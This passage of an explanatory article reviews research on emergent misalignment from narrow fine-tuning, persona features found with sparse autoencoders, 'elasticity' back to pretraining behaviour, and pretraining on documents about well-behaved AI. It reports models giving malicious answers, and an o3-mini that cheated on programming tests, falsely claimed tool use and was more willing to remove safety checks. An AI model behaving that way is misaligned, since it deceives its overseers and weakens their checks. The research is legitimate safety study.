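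Betley's group also tested models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. These gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the insecure-code model, which refused to give a recipe for napalm. A loss of refusal behaviour therefore can't explain the result, although a loss of polish might explain some of the milder answers.

### Tracing the change to characters

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. The same happened to a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so emergent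 misalignment cannot be only the removal of that training.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for bad advice. This also produced broad misalignment, although a reward carries far less information than a written answer. They suggest that such behaviour is easy to specify because the model already represents it. The model's written reasoning sometimes included the name of the persona it was adopting, such as "bad boy".

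The group looked for these characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features as a crosscoder does, but from one model. They took the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features that became most active after fine-tuning on bad advice, and added each to the original model's internal states to test its effect. The feature with the strongest effect responds, in pretraining text, to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the group called it the toxic persona. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better.

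The group had trained the dictionary on pretraining text, so it was bound to describe the change mostly in terms of features already found there. The experiments show that these existing features are enough to produce and reduce the misbehaviour, but fine-tuning may also have created new ones. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of bad behaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories of villains and domination. This shows what the features respond to, but testing whether such stories taught the model the behaviour would require pretraining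 a model without them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pretrained model's internal states for a question could help predict how aligned its answer would be after narrow fine-tuning.

### Why a small change can still be dangerous

Training very few numbers can produce emergent misalignment. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and others produced it by adding a rank-one adapter to a single weight matrix. In a model with 14 billion parameters, such an adapter has at most about 19,000 numbers. The largest matrices inside such a model's blocks each hold about 0.5% of its weights. If weights are of similar size throughout the model, an update as large as one of these matrices would change the full model by about 7% of its length (√0.005).

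So few numbers can hardly encode how a villain would answer questions about boredom, marriage and politics. Most of that knowledge must already have been in the model, which supports the idea that fine-tuning selects among existing behaviours. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives further support. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adding an honesty direction from the original model lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. The fine-tuned model could evidently still use the original representation of honesty.

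But by the same argument, a small change can still be harmful. If a model had a thousand equally likely characters, choosing one would take about 10 bits, whether it was a patient teacher or a poisoner. The harm depends on what the base model contains and which part of it training selects. Neither the distance in weights nor the amount of added information measures that. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University who was not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine that it supports a growing suspicion that all current alignment methods are "highly superficial".

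Whether a model has a malicious disposition or consistently plays a malicious character also makes little difference to a user, because the answers are the same. The distinction matters for predicting what the model will do in new situations and how it will respond to more training. If fine-tuning had only selected another character, a little training should bring the old one back.

Wang and colleagues retrained a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. After 35 training steps on fewer than 150 examples of secure code, its misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the broad misalignment was easier to reverse than the habit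 of writing insecure code.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) questions how general this quick recovery is. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on alternating bad and good financial advice, and at first 40 good examples seemed enough to restore it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. Earlier work had linked a sudden turn in the adapter's weights to the onset of misalignment, but in these experiments the turn did not consistently accompany the change in behaviour. The experiments cover one model, so they don't overturn the OpenAI result, but they show that a difference in style can look like a change in values.

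A loss of ability can also look like a change in values. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models after narrow fine-tuning. Deception increased in all of them, including Gemma 4 31B, which changed little overall. The share of coherent answers also fell in every model, by up to 26.5 percentage points. A confused answer can score badly even if the model's dispositions haven't changed.

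Tests of behaviour can also miss a change. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active with only 5% bad data. At that level, the models still gave no misaligned answers in the main test.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation for why alignment is fragile. They argue that a model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour because pretraining uses far more data than alignment does. They call this tendency elasticity.

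Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since better predictions mean fewer bits per token. Let D₁ be the pretraining data and D₂ the much smaller alignment data. Ji and colleagues ask what happens to the compression of each when the model must also fit a small amount of new data. Under their assumptions, compression of both gets worse, in the ratio

change on D₂ / change on D₁ ≈ |D₁| / |D₂|

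where |D| is the size of a dataset. With 5 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 5 billion of alignment data, the alignment data would suffer about 1,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

A simpler argument gives the same ratio. Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the total loss on both datasets, n₁L₁ + n₂L₂, where n is the number of tokens and L the average loss per token. At a minimum, a tiny shift in the weights leaves the total almost unchanged, so

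n₁ ΔL₁ ≈ −n₂ ΔL₂

and the average loss on the smaller dataset must change n₁/n₂ times as much. In this version the two losses move in opposite directions, so whatever the model loses on the alignment data, it gains in a much smaller amount per token on the pretraining data.

Both arguments assume that the model learned all its data together, with every token counting equally. In practice, post-training comes last, and developers continue it until the model fits the alignment data well, even if those data are a tiny share of the total. The 2010 experiments showed that the order of training examples can matter a great deal. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumption about how probability is spread over possible texts is a weak point.

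In the first of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three points. They then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. They conclude that models resist moving away from pretraining. But the loss also depends on how predictable the texts are, so it may have been lower because the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers.

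In the second, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models that had seen the most positive reviews started out the most positive but turned negative fastest, before the change slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. The group saw the same pattern with safety behaviour, which agrees with other evidence that further training can undo safety training.

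These results fit elasticity, but ordinary learning could produce much of the same pattern. The second round of training pushed the models towards negative reviews, so we can't tell how much of the change was a return to pretraining. Larger models may also have changed faster because they learn more from each example. A better test would train the models on unrelated text after the positive reviews and check whether they drift back to their original mix of opinions. Ji and colleagues also did not test elasticity through a full sequence of pretraining and alignment, which they say would have cost too much.

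### Changing the pretraining data

If dispositions come largely from pretraining, changing the pretraining text should change them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first model learned from ordinary data. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with stories of hostile machines. For the other two, they added artificial documents to the ordinary data, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

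The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. One asked whether the model would design its successor to follow the developers' goals or its own. The artificial documents covered situations from about two thirds of the questions, and the group left out the rest to see whether any effect carried over to them. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option.

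| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit carried over to situations that the documents didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the models at 45% and 51% may have had little preference. The test also measures only which option a model picks when told that it is an AI, and the same model might act differently during a long task.

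Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When a prompt also asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. That gap of 25 points was down from 36 before post-training, so most of the effect survived.

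After post-training, the model pretrained on bad examples unexpectedly chose the misaligned option less often than the model pretrained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, and they cite similar earlier work. If they are right, filtering every bad example out of the pretraining data could have a drawback, and a base model's test score may poorly predict how the finished model will behave.

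Post-training also slightly raised misalignment in the model pretrained on good examples. The group attributes this to a mismatch in subject matter. The safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with misuse and toxic language, while the artificial documents dealt with deception and the pursuit of power. This suggests that post-training does not simply switch on one "good" character that covers every kind of risk.

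### Where to put safety work

If alignment is mostly selection, developers should put more of their safety work into pretraining data. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last 10% of pretraining, and average scores on seven tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. Marks and colleagues recommend writing stories about admirable AI systems, especially to show traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with shutdown. Developers would also need to judge each fine-tuning example by whether the answer is useful and by what it implies about the character who gives it.

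If training can build new goals, a well-behaved base model is less reassuring. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score, which may be something no character in the pretraining text would do. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning. It gave no misaligned answers in their main test, which included questions about ruling the world, but it more often falsely claimed to have used tools it didn't have and was more willing to remove safety checks. These behaviours might still come from a dishonest character, since a feature linked to deception increased some of them in GPT-4o.

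The pretraining experiment can't settle which view is right, because its post-training used only example answers and preference pairs. Researchers could take the same four models and train them by reinforcement learning for increasingly long periods on tasks that reward cheating. If the model pretrained on good examples kept its advantage throughout, that would be evidence for the view that characters learned in pretraining still guide behaviour under heavy training. If all four ended up cheating and deceiving equally often, better pretraining data would offer little protection against this kind of training.
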